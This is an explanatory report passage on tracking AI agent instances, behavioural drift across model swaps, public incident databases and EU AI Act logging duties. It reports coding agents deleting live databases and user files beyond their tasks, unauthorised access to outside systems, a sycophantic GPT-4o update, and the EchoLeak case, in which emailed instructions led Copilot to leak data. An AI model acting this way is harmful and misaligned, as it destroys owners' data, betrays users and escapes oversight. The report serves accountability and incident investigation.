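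Each identifier would link to a system card, a database of the system's incidents, and the instance's parent and sub-agents. Chan and colleagues also want banks that handle an AI system's payment to pass the identifier on to the recipient. A supplier that received the same payment twice could then report the exact instance without knowing anything about the company's software.

The deployer, the organisation that runs the system for its users, would issue the identifiers, which is easy when a user opens a new session. But a user could combine two sessions into a single agent on another computer, and the deployer would see only the two sessions. The invoice company's model provider has a similar problem, because it may not know which agent sent a request. The harness has this information, so the company or its harness supplier is better placed to issue the identifiers.

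The proposal includes rules for some changes. A saved session keeps its identifier when the user reopens it. If a user splits a conversation into two branches, each branch gets its own identifier with a link to the original. Switching models changes the system identifier, so the 09:30 update would turn "payables-2:0417" into "payables-3:0417". If the company keeps the second part, "0417", an investigator can still connect the agent's work before and after the update.

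*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) widened the definition of an instance to include its tools and memory as well as its history. It compares instances to running programs on a computer, each with its own process number. Under this definition, two invoice agents with different notes are clearly separate instances, but it is less clear whether one agent becomes a new instance when it gains a tool. The comparison suggests that it doesn't, since a program keeps its process number while the contents of its memory change.

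The 2025 paper also separates the identifier from the identity binding and certification it can carry. Identity binding links the agent to a legal person, such as the invoice company. Certification supports a statement about the agent, such as which tools it can use. A trusted intermediary could hold the legal name and release it only to someone with a valid claim. A supplier could then check that a real company was responsible for the agent without learning which clerk ran it.

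Certificates can go out of date. One that described the invoice agent as able only to draft payments would be false from 13:00, and somebody would have to revoke it. Certifiers can also be careless. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that websites with a privacy certificate from the company TRUSTe were significantly less trustworthy than those without one.

### Theft and tracking

An attacker could attach the invoice agent's identifier to a different agent and use it to send fraudulent requests. Encrypted connections can stop people from altering an identifier in transit, and digital signatures make it hard to forge. To stop an attacker from reusing a genuine identifier, the system also has to tie it cryptographically to each of the agent's outputs.

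Copying is harder to prevent. *AI Identity* (2026) argues that nobody can enforce the uniqueness of an instance without tying it to particular hardware, because anyone with the model weights can run them in many places at once. Chan and colleagues therefore advise investigators not to treat an identifier as conclusive evidence, since the victim of a theft could be blamed for the thief's actions.

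Identifiers also make tracking easier, since different services could compare the ones they have received, much as advertisers do with cookies. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) gives the example of a traveller looking for a flight. Visits to airline websites reveal little, but instructions to an agent could disclose a medical condition, a budget and a job interview that the traveller's employer doesn't know about. Flanagan points out that a service can often check an agent's authority without knowing who granted it.

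Leaked activity records would help attackers too. They could find out which agents handle money and which websites those agents read, and then plant malicious instructions on those sites.

One way to limit tracking is to give the agent a different identifier for each outside service and keep a private table that connects them. The services could not match their records with each other, though an investigator with the table still could. But outsiders would find it harder to notice that one agent was causing trouble in several places.

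### Registries and agent cards

An identifier is useful only if people can look it up. An agent registry lists each agent with a name and an owner. Microsoft's Agent 365 product includes a registry that is meant to cover all the agents in an organisation, including those from other suppliers.

According to Semperis, a security company, an entry in Microsoft's registry includes the agent's name, owners, creator and dates, but the identity that the agent uses to sign in is optional. If the creator leaves it out, an investigator who found that identity in a payment log would have no direct way to find the agent's owner. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) would close this gap by putting a persistent identifier in every audit log entry and naming a human owner for each agent.

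The Agent Name Service, a draft open specification, works across organisations. Its sample name, "v1.0.0.payments.example.com", combines a version number with a web domain, so other parties can check who controls the agent. A name like this can't distinguish the invoice agent from a sub-agent running the same release. For this reason, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends identifiers that distinguish otherwise identical agents.

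Governments are planning similar schemes. Stan reports in *Estonia to give AI agents their own ID numbers* (2026) that Estonia wants to give agents their own ID numbers so that people don't have to hand over their entire digital identity. Ilves explains in *Built for Delegation* (2026) that the plan extends Estonia's existing system for delegating authority, rather than giving agents legal rights as press coverage suggested.

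*Agentic Explainability at Scale* (Elsayed and Jones, 2026) draws on a survey of 370 executives and interviews with ten AI governance practitioners and other experts at companies that were expanding their use of agents. Almost all the interviewees said a company should begin with an inventory of which agents exist, who owns them, where they run and whether they are active. At some companies, employees had built thousands of agents with simple tools, and nobody was monitoring them.

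The next thing they wanted was an agent card, which would describe each agent in more detail. It would include:

- the owner and developer
- a risk assessment
- the tools and other agents it interacts with
- its inputs, outputs and expected behaviour
- how much it does without a person
- evidence that it has only the access it needs

The last field is needed because agents often run with the access rights of the employee who created them. One interviewee in healthcare explained that an employee with access to patient records could share an agent with a colleague without that access, who could then reach the records through the agent. A registry with only the agent's name and owner would not show this.

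In the survey, 76.1% of the executives rated audit trails as critical or highly critical, and 80.2% said the same of automatic blocks on policy violations. The preference for starting with an inventory comes from the ten interviews. Elsayed and Jones describe their method in one sentence and don't explain how they chose the participants. Both work for Credo AI, which sells AI governance software. Their conclusion is still plausible, because a company can't write a card for an agent it doesn't know about.

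A registry gives an agent what *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) calls thin identity, a link to a responsible person. The paper argues that the law will also need thick identity, which means sorting AI agents into lasting units with coherent goals, so that penalties fall on the agent that misbehaved. It proposes company-like legal entities that humans own and AIs run. The AIs in charge would have an incentive to share control only with AIs that had the same goals, because others might waste the entity's money. Nobody has tested this prediction about future agents.

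Thin identity is enough to establish which company must repay a supplier. It can't establish whether last month's tests still apply to today's agent.

### What must continue and what may change

People disagree about what makes an agent the same over time. If the model defines the agent, the 09:30 update created a new one. Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, take the opposite view and define the persistent agent as

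P = (I, M, B)

An instance consists of its identity, such as its name, role and values; its memory, including unfinished work; and its "body", meaning its code, prompts, tools and policies. The model, the harness that runs it, the computer and the chat channels are all replaceable. The instance's three parts can change too, as long as someone authorises the change and the history remains traceable.

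| Operation | What changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Restart | Nothing but the running process | Same agent |
| Migration | Model, harness, computer or chat channel | Same agent, after checks |
| Evolution | Code, prompts, tools or policies | Same agent with a new version of its body |
| Replication | Two copies run from one saved state | Shared history, but the copies need coordination |
| Fork | One copy becomes independent | New agent |

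The 09:30 model update counts as a migration here, and the bank-payment tool counts as evolution. The invoice agent would remain the same agent all day.

A copied name and memory can't settle which copy is the successor, because both copies have them. Zhao and Zhao leave the decision to a human custodian, who may delegate it. The handover works as follows:

1. The old agent stops accepting work, and the system withdraws its authority to act.
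2. The system saves the agent's identity, memory, code version and unfinished tasks.
3. It checks the saved files and what the new setup can do.
4. It connects the agent to the new model, computer or channel.
5. It loads the saved state and starts new sessions.
6. After final checks, it gives the successor a higher authority number and resumes the tasks.

If the old agent later tries to finish a payment, the system can reject its outdated number.

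Zhao and Zhao tested this on their own software. They moved one agent between two computers, switched it from Codex to Claude Code, and replaced Slack with Telegram. The agent kept its identity, memory and code version, as well as the identifiers of 22 earlier tasks. In a separate experiment, five agents moved from Codex to another system, Muse, and back. All five finished their tasks on the first attempt.

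These tasks were simple sums, and a person supervised the moves. The results show that an agent's files and unfinished work can survive a move, but Zhao and Zhao do not claim that its behaviour stays the same. The protection also works only if every copy obeys the authority numbers. A stolen copy with a working bank credential could ignore them, so the bank would have to cancel the credential.

### Measuring identity drift

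Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, test behaviour directly. They describe an agent and its successor as

A = (M, Σ, P) and A′ = (M′, Σ, P)

M is the model, Σ is the external state, such as the agent's role description and memories, and P is the interaction protocol, which covers the task and the prompt format. (These letters had different meanings in the previous formula.) Only the model changes between A and A′. The agent's identity has drifted if A and A′ differ in behaviour by more than reruns of A differ from each other. Liu and Han used the same comparison with reruns to look for harness effects.

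Kang and colleagues used 96 test items from 12 regulated fields. In many of them, someone pressed the agent to break a rule, for example by claiming that the matter was urgent. They gave three open-weight models the same files, which contained a role description and three invented memories of resisting pressure. They tested each model under four conditions: with these files, in a repeat session, without the files, and with an added instruction to stay the same after the update. They ran each item five times per model and condition, for a total of 5,760 runs. Another AI model judged whether the agent's final choice followed the rules.

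| Model | Runs that followed the rules | Difference in the repeat session | Effect of the role and memory files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-31B | 97.1% | −0.8 points | +5.8 points |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94.5% | +0.2 points | +1.2 points |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 93.8% | −0.5 points | −0.2 points |

Swapping models produced statistically significant drift between GLM and Gemma (3.3 points) and between Gemma and DeepSeek (2.5 points), but not between GLM and DeepSeek (0.7 points). The agent's role and memory files had a clear effect only on Gemma, so copying them to a new model doesn't guarantee that they will influence it as before. The instruction to stay the same had no clear effect on any model.

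Before each scenario, the researchers also asked the agent how it would handle pressure to break a rule. The judge rated every answer as a strong or absolute commitment to the rules. A company that checked its agent after an update only by asking it questions would have found no drift. Some of the measures proposed in *Agent Identity Evals* (Perrier and Bennett, 2025) compare an agent's descriptions of itself over time, so they could also miss this kind of change.

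The evidence for drift is modest. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between Gemma and DeepSeek runs from 0.1 to 5.3 points, and Kang and colleagues did not correct for multiple comparisons. The interval for GLM and DeepSeek runs from −1.8 to 3.5, so a real difference of 3 points is possible. Two models with the same average could also break different rules. The test used multiple-choice questions, so it doesn't measure how often an agent would make an improper payment.

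The memories were also the same for every model, but a working agent writes its own. Kang and colleagues cite an experiment by Goyal and Ray in which accuracy shifted by 9 to 13 points when a new model took over compressed notes in ordinary language. Notes with fixed fields transferred reliably. The invoice company could therefore reduce the risk by storing the agent's notes about suppliers in fixed fields.

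### A resumed session that lost its role

An agent can also lose its instructions while its model and memory stay the same. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) examines a personal agent called Paul, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5. In February 2026, after a series of automatic check-ins, its user greeted it on the chat service Discord. The agent replied as if Paul were someone else and denied that it could send messages there.

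The harness sent Paul's role description only when the session began. Whenever the session resumed, the model received the earlier conversation but not the role, the check-in instructions or the information about Discord. In one reconstruction, the system prompt shrank from 44,654 characters to 27,478 between the first turn and the second.

Fraile Navarro reproduced the fault with the same model. The agent failed in 37 of 40 sessions without the role description and in none of the 20 sessions that kept it. A single automatic check-in was enough to cause the failure. When the agent talked with a person instead, it continued as Paul in all 20 sessions, even without the description. Restoring the description at the next message prevented the failure in all 10 sessions.

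Many failures were hard to notice. In 13 of the 37 failed sessions, the agent resumed normal conversation after the user corrected it. When Fraile Navarro then asked who the user was talking to, only 1 of 18 agents that seemed to have recovered still answered as Paul, compared with 17 of 17 in the control group. Fraile Navarro revised the scoring method after the scorers disagreed, but the original method gave similar results (0 of 18 and 15 of 17).

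The experiments cover only one model and one way of running it, but a similar fault could affect the invoice agent if its harness handled resumed sessions in the same way. The agent might still process ordinary invoices correctly and fail only when one arrived without an order number, because it no longer had the instruction to query such invoices. Its registry entry, memory and conversation history would all look normal.

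A configuration record from the start of the run would be misleading here, since the instructions were present at that point. Each time the harness calls the model, it should instead save a hash of the instructions it sends. Any unexpected change in the hash would reveal the fault, and the company would not need to store the full text every time.

### Three rules for opening a new record

The company could open a new record for its agent after any change, only after a material change (one that could alter what the agent does or is allowed to do), or only after a measured change in behaviour. The table applies each rule to the invoice agent's day, with a few events added.

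| Event | Any change | Material change | Measured change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider updates the model | New record | New record | New record if tests find drift |
| An administrator adds the bank-payment tool | New record | New record | New record if the tests reveal its effect |
| The agent saves a supplier's phone number | New record | No new record | Probably no new record |
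| The agent saves a note never to check one supplier | New record | New record | New record if the tests cover that supplier |
| A resumed session loses its instructions | New record if the harness detects it | New record if the harness detects it | New record if the tests cover resumed sessions |
| The company copies the agent | Unclear | No new record, if the settings stay the same | No new record at first |

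Recording every change is the most complete option, but it makes the important entries hard to find. If the agent saves a note after each of 60 invoices, the entry for its new bank-payment tool is one of more than 60. This rule best suits an automatic log that nobody has to review line by line.

Waiting for a measured change would avoid paperwork for harmless updates, but it is slow. Kang and colleagues used 480 runs for each version of an agent, and their confidence intervals for the swaps were still more than 5 points wide. The invoice agent could send money as soon as it had the tool, long before anyone finished testing the change. A new permission is also worth recording even if the agent never uses it in a test.

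The material-change rule is the best default. Its main weakness is that a person or software has to notice each change and judge correctly whether it is material. Regular behavioural tests can help. If the agent's results drift although the log contains no material change, the company should look for something it missed, such as lost instructions or an unannounced model update.

A fork needs its own rule. Suppose the company copies the agent at 17:00 to clear a backlog of 20 unpaid invoices, worth €500 each. Both copies have the same settings, memory, identifier and bank credential. If both also have the full list of invoices, each could pay all 20, and the company would lose €10,000. Neither copy's configuration has changed, and in a behavioural test they would look like two reruns of the same agent.

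The company should therefore open a record whenever it creates an instance. Zhao and Zhao would let one authorised successor keep the original identity but would treat an independent copy as a new agent. The branching rule from the 2024 identifier proposal gives each copy its own identifier and links both to the original. This rule is clearer for an investigator, who can tell at once whether a payment came before or after the fork. To prevent the double payments, the company would also have to divide the invoices between the copies and give each copy its own bank credential.

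From then on, each copy needs its own change history. If one copy saves a note never to check a certain supplier, only that copy's record should change. If the company later merges the copies' memories, Chan and colleagues would treat the result as another new instance, with links to both copies. An investigator could follow those links to find which copy wrote the note.

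## Incident databases

An incident database collects reports of harm or near-harm from many organisations and files them by event, whichever model, harness or tool was involved. An investigator who has traced a bad payment to one copy of the invoice agent can use one to look for similar cases elsewhere, since the company's own records cover only its own agents.

Two public databases record incidents differently. Human editors at the AI Incident Database write a short entry for each event and attach press articles, court filings and other reports to it. The OECD, an organisation of 38 countries, runs a monitor that automatically finds and classifies events in the news.

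### Incidents, hazards and issues

The OECD's definitions come from Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*. An AI incident is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these harms:

- injury or damage to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights
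- harm to property, communities or the environment

Financial loss counts as harm to property, and the definition explicitly covers interactions between agents. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident, so near misses are hazards.

The AI Incident Database's current rules, set out in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), define an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played an important role. The usual test is whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. An issue is an alleged harm that has not yet occurred or been detected. Editors record allegations without ruling on whether they are true.

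A near harm counts as an incident only if something independent of the system prevented the damage. It usually doesn't count if a built-in safeguard worked as designed. Applied to the invoice agent, the two schemes would probably give these results:

| What happens | OECD | AI Incident Database |
|---|---|---|
| The agent pays €900 to a fraudster | Incident | Incident |
| The agent sends €900 to a fraudster, but an employee at the bank stops the transfer | Hazard | Incident |
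| The agent requests a €4,000 transfer to a fraudster, and the clerk rejects it | Hazard | Usually not an incident |
| Researchers show in a test that a fraudster could trick the agent | Hazard | Issue |

The clerk's rejection usually wouldn't qualify because the guide's definition of an AI system can include human operators and company procedures, which makes the approval step a safeguard inside the system.

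### One entry or a thousand

Two years after the AI Incident Database opened in 2020, its editors had a backlog of reports about risks that had not yet led to a known harm. In *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) give the example of facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints. The editors had received at least nine reports about these systems but knew of no case in which one had misidentified a Palestinian. Such reports could go into the new category of "issues".

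The opposite problem would arise if every misidentification became public, because editors couldn't write up each one by hand. McGregor and colleagues therefore introduced the variant, a separate incident that involves the same AI system as a known incident and has similar causes and harms. Variants are grouped under the first incident, and their identifiers have three parts:

namespace : incident number . variant number

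"AIID:2000.3" would refer to variant 3 of incident 2000 in the AI Incident Database. Without a variant number, the identifier would refer to the original incident. The namespace, "AIID", shows which organisation issued the number, so national databases could use the same format without confusion.

Suppose that invoice agents make a thousand double payments. The number of entries depends on what the sources describe.

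| What the sources describe | Likely filing |
|---|---|
| One company's agent makes all 1,000 payments in one night | One incident |
| The same product makes the same mistake at 1,000 companies | One incident and 999 variants |
| Different or unknown products make the mistake at 1,000 companies | Up to 1,000 incidents, some linked as related |
| A study estimates 1,000 double payments but identifies no particular case | One issue |

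Editors can depart from these defaults by giving a repeated failure its own incident number if grouping it would hide a different victim, place or official response. They can also file a coordinated operation as one incident, which would probably suit the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face that roughly 700 agents joined.

For agents, the hardest part of the variant test is deciding what counts as the same system. The guide warns researchers that a product can change substantially under the same brand name, but it doesn't specify how large an update must be to create a different system. If the 1,000 companies used one harness with three different models, an editor could reasonably count one system or three.

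### Three entries on agents

Three entries from 2026 show how much the AI Incident Database records about an agent's parts. *Incident 1469* (2026) concerns PocketOS, whose software handles bookings for car-rental companies. In April, an agent in the code editor Cursor was working on a task in a test environment when it deleted the company's live database and backups. The agent reportedly used an access token with broad permissions at Railway, the company's hosting provider.

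The other two involve GPT-5.6 Sol in the days after its July release. In *Incident 1671* (2026), the investor Matt Shumer lost most of the files in his Mac's home directory when a sub-agent made a mistake during a cleanup. In *Incident 1672* (2026), the software engineer Bruno Lemos asked for test data, and the agent later emptied a table in his live database because the project's test settings pointed to it.

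| | Incident 1469 | Incident 1671 | Incident 1672 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Tag: Claude Opus 4.6 | Tag: GPT-5.6 Sol | Tag: GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Harness | Tag: Cursor, no release number | Tag: Codex, no release number | Tag: Codex, no release number |
| Tools | Tag: Railway API | No specific tag | Tag: production database servers |
| Permissions | Broad access token, in the description only | High-autonomy mode, in the description only | Not stated |

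These tags are all in one field for "implicated AI systems", which also holds broad classes such as "chatbots". The harness, tools and permissions have no fields of their own. A reader can find other entries with the Codex tag, but would have to read the descriptions to find other agents with overly broad access tokens.

Permissions were especially relevant to the lost files. Willison (2026) quotes a statement in which Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI said the company had investigated "a handful of reports". The deletions were most common when Codex had full access to the computer and ran without a sandbox or automatic review. The entry on Shumer's files doesn't show whether his agent ran that way.

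Under the filing rules, the two July entries have separate numbers, although they cite the same four articles and link to each other as similar incidents. Separate numbers are reasonable because the causes differ. The OECD monitor instead has a single entry, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), for deletions that several developers reported. Merging the two databases without checking for overlap would mean counting some losses twice.

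The OECD entries include fields for the industry, people affected, type of harm and system's task, but none for the model version, harness, tools or permissions. Some of the automatic labels are also doubtful. The task listed for the GPT-5.6 deletions is "content generation". The PocketOS entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), lists real estate as one of the industries, although the company's customers rent out cars.

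### Finding the cause

An entry can accurately describe what happened without explaining why. The AI Incident Database has a scheme for classifying technical causes, which *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) describes, but people using the scheme have to work from public information. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a Korean chatbot that insulted minority groups. The cause listed under the scheme is "distributional bias". With more information, an investigator might have found a more specific cause, such as biased instructions to the people who rated the chatbot's answers during training.

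Their own framework sorts the possible causes of an agent's failure into three kinds. The examples here are for an invoice agent that pays a fraudster.

| Kind of cause | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and feedback, learning methods, system prompt, harness | The harness doesn't flag changes to a supplier's bank details |
| Contextual factors | The task, the tools, and the information available | An email contains false bank details |
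| Cognitive errors | Mistakes in observation, understanding, decision-making or action | The agent overlooks the new account number |

System and contextual factors make a cognitive error more likely, and the error leads directly to the harm. "Cognitive" refers to visible flaws in the agent's behaviour and doesn't imply a human-like mind. The agent might overlook the new account number (observation), or see it without treating it as a warning sign (understanding). It might recognise the risk but pay anyway to meet a deadline (decision-making). Or it might decide to check with the supplier and send the question to the fraudster's address (action).

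Even a developer can struggle to identify a system factor. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI concluded that several training changes that had each looked beneficial might together have caused the problem.

Investigators need three classes of evidence to test these explanations. Ezell and colleagues separate what belongs in an incident report from what the developer or deployer should keep in case investigators ask for it.

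| Evidence | In the report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted logs, or the parts that aren't sensitive | All inputs and outputs of the model and the other components, with times and identifiers |
| System documentation | Links to public documents, the exact model and system version, and non-sensitive settings | Training and test details, safeguards, and a change log for each version |
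| Tool information | Each tool's name, version, possible actions, data access and login requirements | What the agent tried to do, how it got access, what the tool returned, and the tool's state before and after |

System documentation mainly helps test system factors, and tool information helps test contextual ones. The agent's actions and reasoning text can help with all three kinds of cause, although the reasoning text may not reflect how the model reached its decision. For serious incidents, investigators may also need secure access to the original model and harness to recreate the failure.

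Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping full logs for longer when an agent does risky work, even if nobody has reported a problem. They count making financial decisions as risky, so the suggestion would cover the invoice agent.

The three entries in the AI Incident Database fall well short of this list because they identify the model but not the harness release, settings or tool versions. The database's editors rely on public sources, so they can't add these details without help from the companies involved. A planned international reporting form might not collect them either. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) proposes 29 criteria for reports, seven of them mandatory, and suggests that countries could issue additional guidelines for collecting information about causes from people with privileged access.

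### What the public learned about EchoLeak

Ezell and colleagues apply their framework to EchoLeak, an email flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported and Microsoft fixed. On those facts, EchoLeak would be a hazard under the OECD's definitions and an issue in the AI Incident Database. The public advisories established something about each kind of cause but left an important question about each unanswered.

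| Kind of cause | Established | Undecided |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | The harness didn't filter out the malicious input or stop confidential data from reaching an outsider | How the filters worked, and why they failed |
| Contextual factors | An attacker could put instructions into an inbox that Copilot could read | What kinds of email would trigger the failure |
| Cognitive errors | Copilot followed the instructions | Whether it mistook them for its user's request, or recognised them as malicious and complied anyway |

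The answer to the last question affects the remedy. If the model couldn't tell the attacker's text from the user's, clearer labels on outside material might help. If it recognised the attack and still complied, labels would probably achieve little, and Microsoft would have to rely more on retraining or on blocking the outgoing data.

Microsoft may know the answers, but a company with a similar email agent can't tell from the advisories whether its own agent has the same weakness.

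### Patterns across suppliers

Filing by event has the advantage of starting with the harm. A company that has lost its database can report the loss without knowing whether the model, the harness or a permission caused it. Later articles, court findings and official responses go under the same incident number, so the entry can improve as people learn more.

An incident database brings together failures that no single supplier would see. In the PocketOS case, a Claude model in Cursor deleted live data while working on a task in a test environment. Less than three months later, GPT-5.6 Sol deleted Lemos's live data while preparing test data. The models came from different developers, but both agents could reach the live database from work that shouldn't have touched it. This suggests that a company could take the precaution of keeping live credentials out of test environments, whichever model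 it uses.

But the PocketOS page doesn't link to either of the July entries, so a reader has to notice the connection. Its three automatic suggestions, which are based on similar text, are about a computer game with poor balance, a security robot that fell into a fountain, and the theft of cryptocurrency from an investment fund. Software could find better matches if entries had separate fields for permissions and the type of environment.

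Broad categories can also hide differences between incidents. Ezell and colleagues cite two accidents with the same model of self-driving car, one after unexpected braking and the other after the car misidentified a stop sign. A database could classify both as collisions with similar injuries and the same technical cause, even though engineers would need to fix a different problem in each case.

### Coverage and totals

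In mid-November 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards. The AI Incident Database is far smaller. Its numbering had reached at least Incident 1783, which appears on its page for *Large language model developers*, though editors retire some numbers when they merge duplicates.

Much of the difference comes from what each database accepts. The OECD total includes remote hazards that would not help someone investigating an invoice agent, such as Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-centre components and a forecast that Germany will lose 800,000 jobs over 15 years.

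Incident counts also depend on where editors look. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports 148 new entries in the AI Incident Database from May to July 2026, up from 109 in the previous edition. At least 15 of the new entries concern Kosovo, because Atherton searched its local news for incidents that the foreign press had missed. Only 11 are in the group for agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse, but this doesn't mean that AI causes more harm in Kosovo than agents do worldwide.

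Both databases depend heavily on the press, and the OECD acknowledges in *AI Incidents* that media reports probably cover only a small subset of incidents. According to one article on the July deletions, Shumer's post about his lost files had 4.5 million views. Someone with fewer followers could have lost just as much without any journalist hearing about it. The AI Incident Database accepts variants that nobody has reported elsewhere, which could help fill this gap, but none of the three agent entries lists any.

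Near misses are even scarcer. Aviation and healthcare collect reports of them, which can reveal a weakness before anyone gets hurt. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) discusses near-miss reporting for AI, drawing on nine case studies of incident reporting in safety-critical industries. A clerk who catches an agent's mistake and rejects a fraudulent payment has useful evidence about the agent, but the incident doesn't become a news story. The company has little reason to publicise the mistake and can keep it private unless a law requires a report.

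### The missing denominator

Even a complete list of incidents couldn't show which agent is safest, because it leaves out the runs in which nothing went wrong. The number of entries for an agent depends on three things:

entries = runs × harm rate × share of harms that reach the database

Suppose agent A completes 1,000,000 runs and causes harm in 0.01% of them, or 100 cases. Agent B completes 10,000 runs and causes harm in 0.2%, or 20 cases. If one harm in ten reaches the database, A has 10 entries and B has 2. A has five times as many entries, although B is 20 times as likely to cause harm per run.

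For this reason, Atherton and McGregor warn against using incident counts to compare safety without a defensible measure of exposure. The OECD's overview page describes an exponential increase in incidents, while its monitor reports that they have fallen as a share of all AI news. Both can be true if AI news has grown faster than incidents, but a count of news articles doesn't measure exposure the way a count of runs would.

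The people who operate agents are better placed to calculate a rate. When Anthropic searched its transcripts for unauthorised access to outside systems, it could compare the four cases it found with about 481 million transcripts. If the invoice company's logs contain 12,000 runs and three wrong payments, its error rate is 0.025%. The company could also calculate how often the clerk had to stop a payment, which would show, before any money went missing, whether the agent was getting less reliable.

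## What laws and standards require to be recorded

Reporting to either public database is voluntary, but some laws require companies to report serious AI incidents to the authorities and to keep documentation and logs. The EU's AI Act is the most detailed of these laws. It regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025). The Act therefore requires separate records for models and for systems.

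### Model duties and system duties in the EU AI Act

A general-purpose model is one that can do many kinds of task, such as a GPT or Claude model. Its developer must keep technical documentation. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 11 Technical Documentation Referred to in Article 53(1), Point (a)* reproduces the list of required contents, which starts with a general description of the model and the tasks it is meant to perform. The level of detail required depends on the model's size and risk.

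The system duties apply mainly to high-risk systems. Some of these are part of a regulated product, such as a medical device. Others are used in one of eight areas, which the law firm Arthur Cox lists as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice. Under the Act, the provider is the company that puts a system on the market under its own name, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it.

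| Record | Unit | Who keeps or files it | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model documentation (Article 53) | General-purpose model | Model developer | The EU's AI Office on request; companies that build on the model get a shorter version |
| Technical documentation (Article 11) | Version of a high-risk system | Provider | National authorities and certification bodies |
| Automatic logs (Articles 12 and 26) | Events over the system's lifetime | Provider or deployer, depending on who controls the logs | Authorities on request |
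| Serious-incident report (Article 73) | Incident | Provider | National authority where the incident happened |

The technical documentation is closer to a configuration record than to a model card. The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires the system's version and its relation to earlier versions, the versions of relevant software, and a description of how the system interacts with other software and AI systems. For an agent, this would cover the harness release and its connections to outside tools. The provider must also keep test logs and test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible (European Union, 2024). If the AI is part of a product such as a medical device, one set of documents covers the whole product (European Commission, *Article 11*).

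*Article 12* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These records must help people identify risks and major changes, and monitor the system in use. The article sets minimum log contents, such as the start and end of each use, only for remote biometric identification systems. Other providers must decide what level of traceability suits their system's purpose. The Act doesn't specify a separate log for each run or a link between an agent and its sub-agents.

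Deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to *Record-Keeping*, BAUER GROUP's draft compliance notes. Problems can take longer than six months to surface. Anthropic, for example, found its January case only in August. The notes also apply the list of logging requirements for biometric systems to every high-risk system, which Article 12 does not.

An incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious damage to property or the environment, major disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider normally has 15 days after learning of a serious incident to report it. A fraudulent payment of €900 would count as an incident in both public databases but probably not as a serious one under the Act, and a payment that the clerk stopped would not qualify at all.

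After reporting, the provider has to investigate. It must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the cause. This requirement is difficult to meet if another company hosts the agent's model and can update it at any time. The provider may need a contract that lets it keep using the old version during an investigation.

### The new dates

Developers of general-purpose models have had to keep documentation since August 2025. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026 or August 2027, depending on the system. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The documentation, logging and log-keeping duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the eight areas, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

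The Omnibus left the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 unchanged (FPF, *EU AI Act Timeline*, 2026) and did not postpone Article 73, so the duty to report serious incidents formally applies already. But it did postpone the article that defines high-risk systems, so the reporting duty seems unlikely to have much effect before December 2027.

Systems already in use when the rules start are exempt until their design changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. A company that relies on the exemption would need dated configuration records to show that its agent's design had not changed significantly. This could be difficult if the agent's harness has a new release every day, since many small changes may add up to a significant one.

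### When a change is a substantial modification

The Act doesn't require a new assessment after every change to a high-risk system. It uses the concept of a substantial modification, which must meet two conditions:

- The provider did not foresee or plan the change in its initial conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements.
- The change affects whether the system meets those requirements, or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed it.

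This test is much narrower than the material-change rule proposed for harness records, under which any new tool needs an entry. It also has greater consequences, because a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system can become its provider, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). So can a company that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

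Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, works through changes to a system that ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs.

| Change | Is it a substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| The retailer also uses it to assess staff for promotion, with new data and video analysis | Probably, unless the initial assessment covered this |
| The retailer uses it for all its vacancies | Unclear |
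| The retailer retrains it on the latest year of applications | Unclear; results may shift between demographic groups |
| The retailer changes the scoring weights and shortlist cut-off in the vendor's settings | Unclear; the risks can change although the code and training data do not |
| The vendor replaces the underlying model, with a large effect on accuracy | Depends on whether the initial assessment anticipated such updates |

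Schnurr describes writing a broad initial assessment as a strategic choice for providers, since it affects who has to reassess the system later. For agents, a very broad assessment has the same drawback as approving a wide range of configurations in advance.

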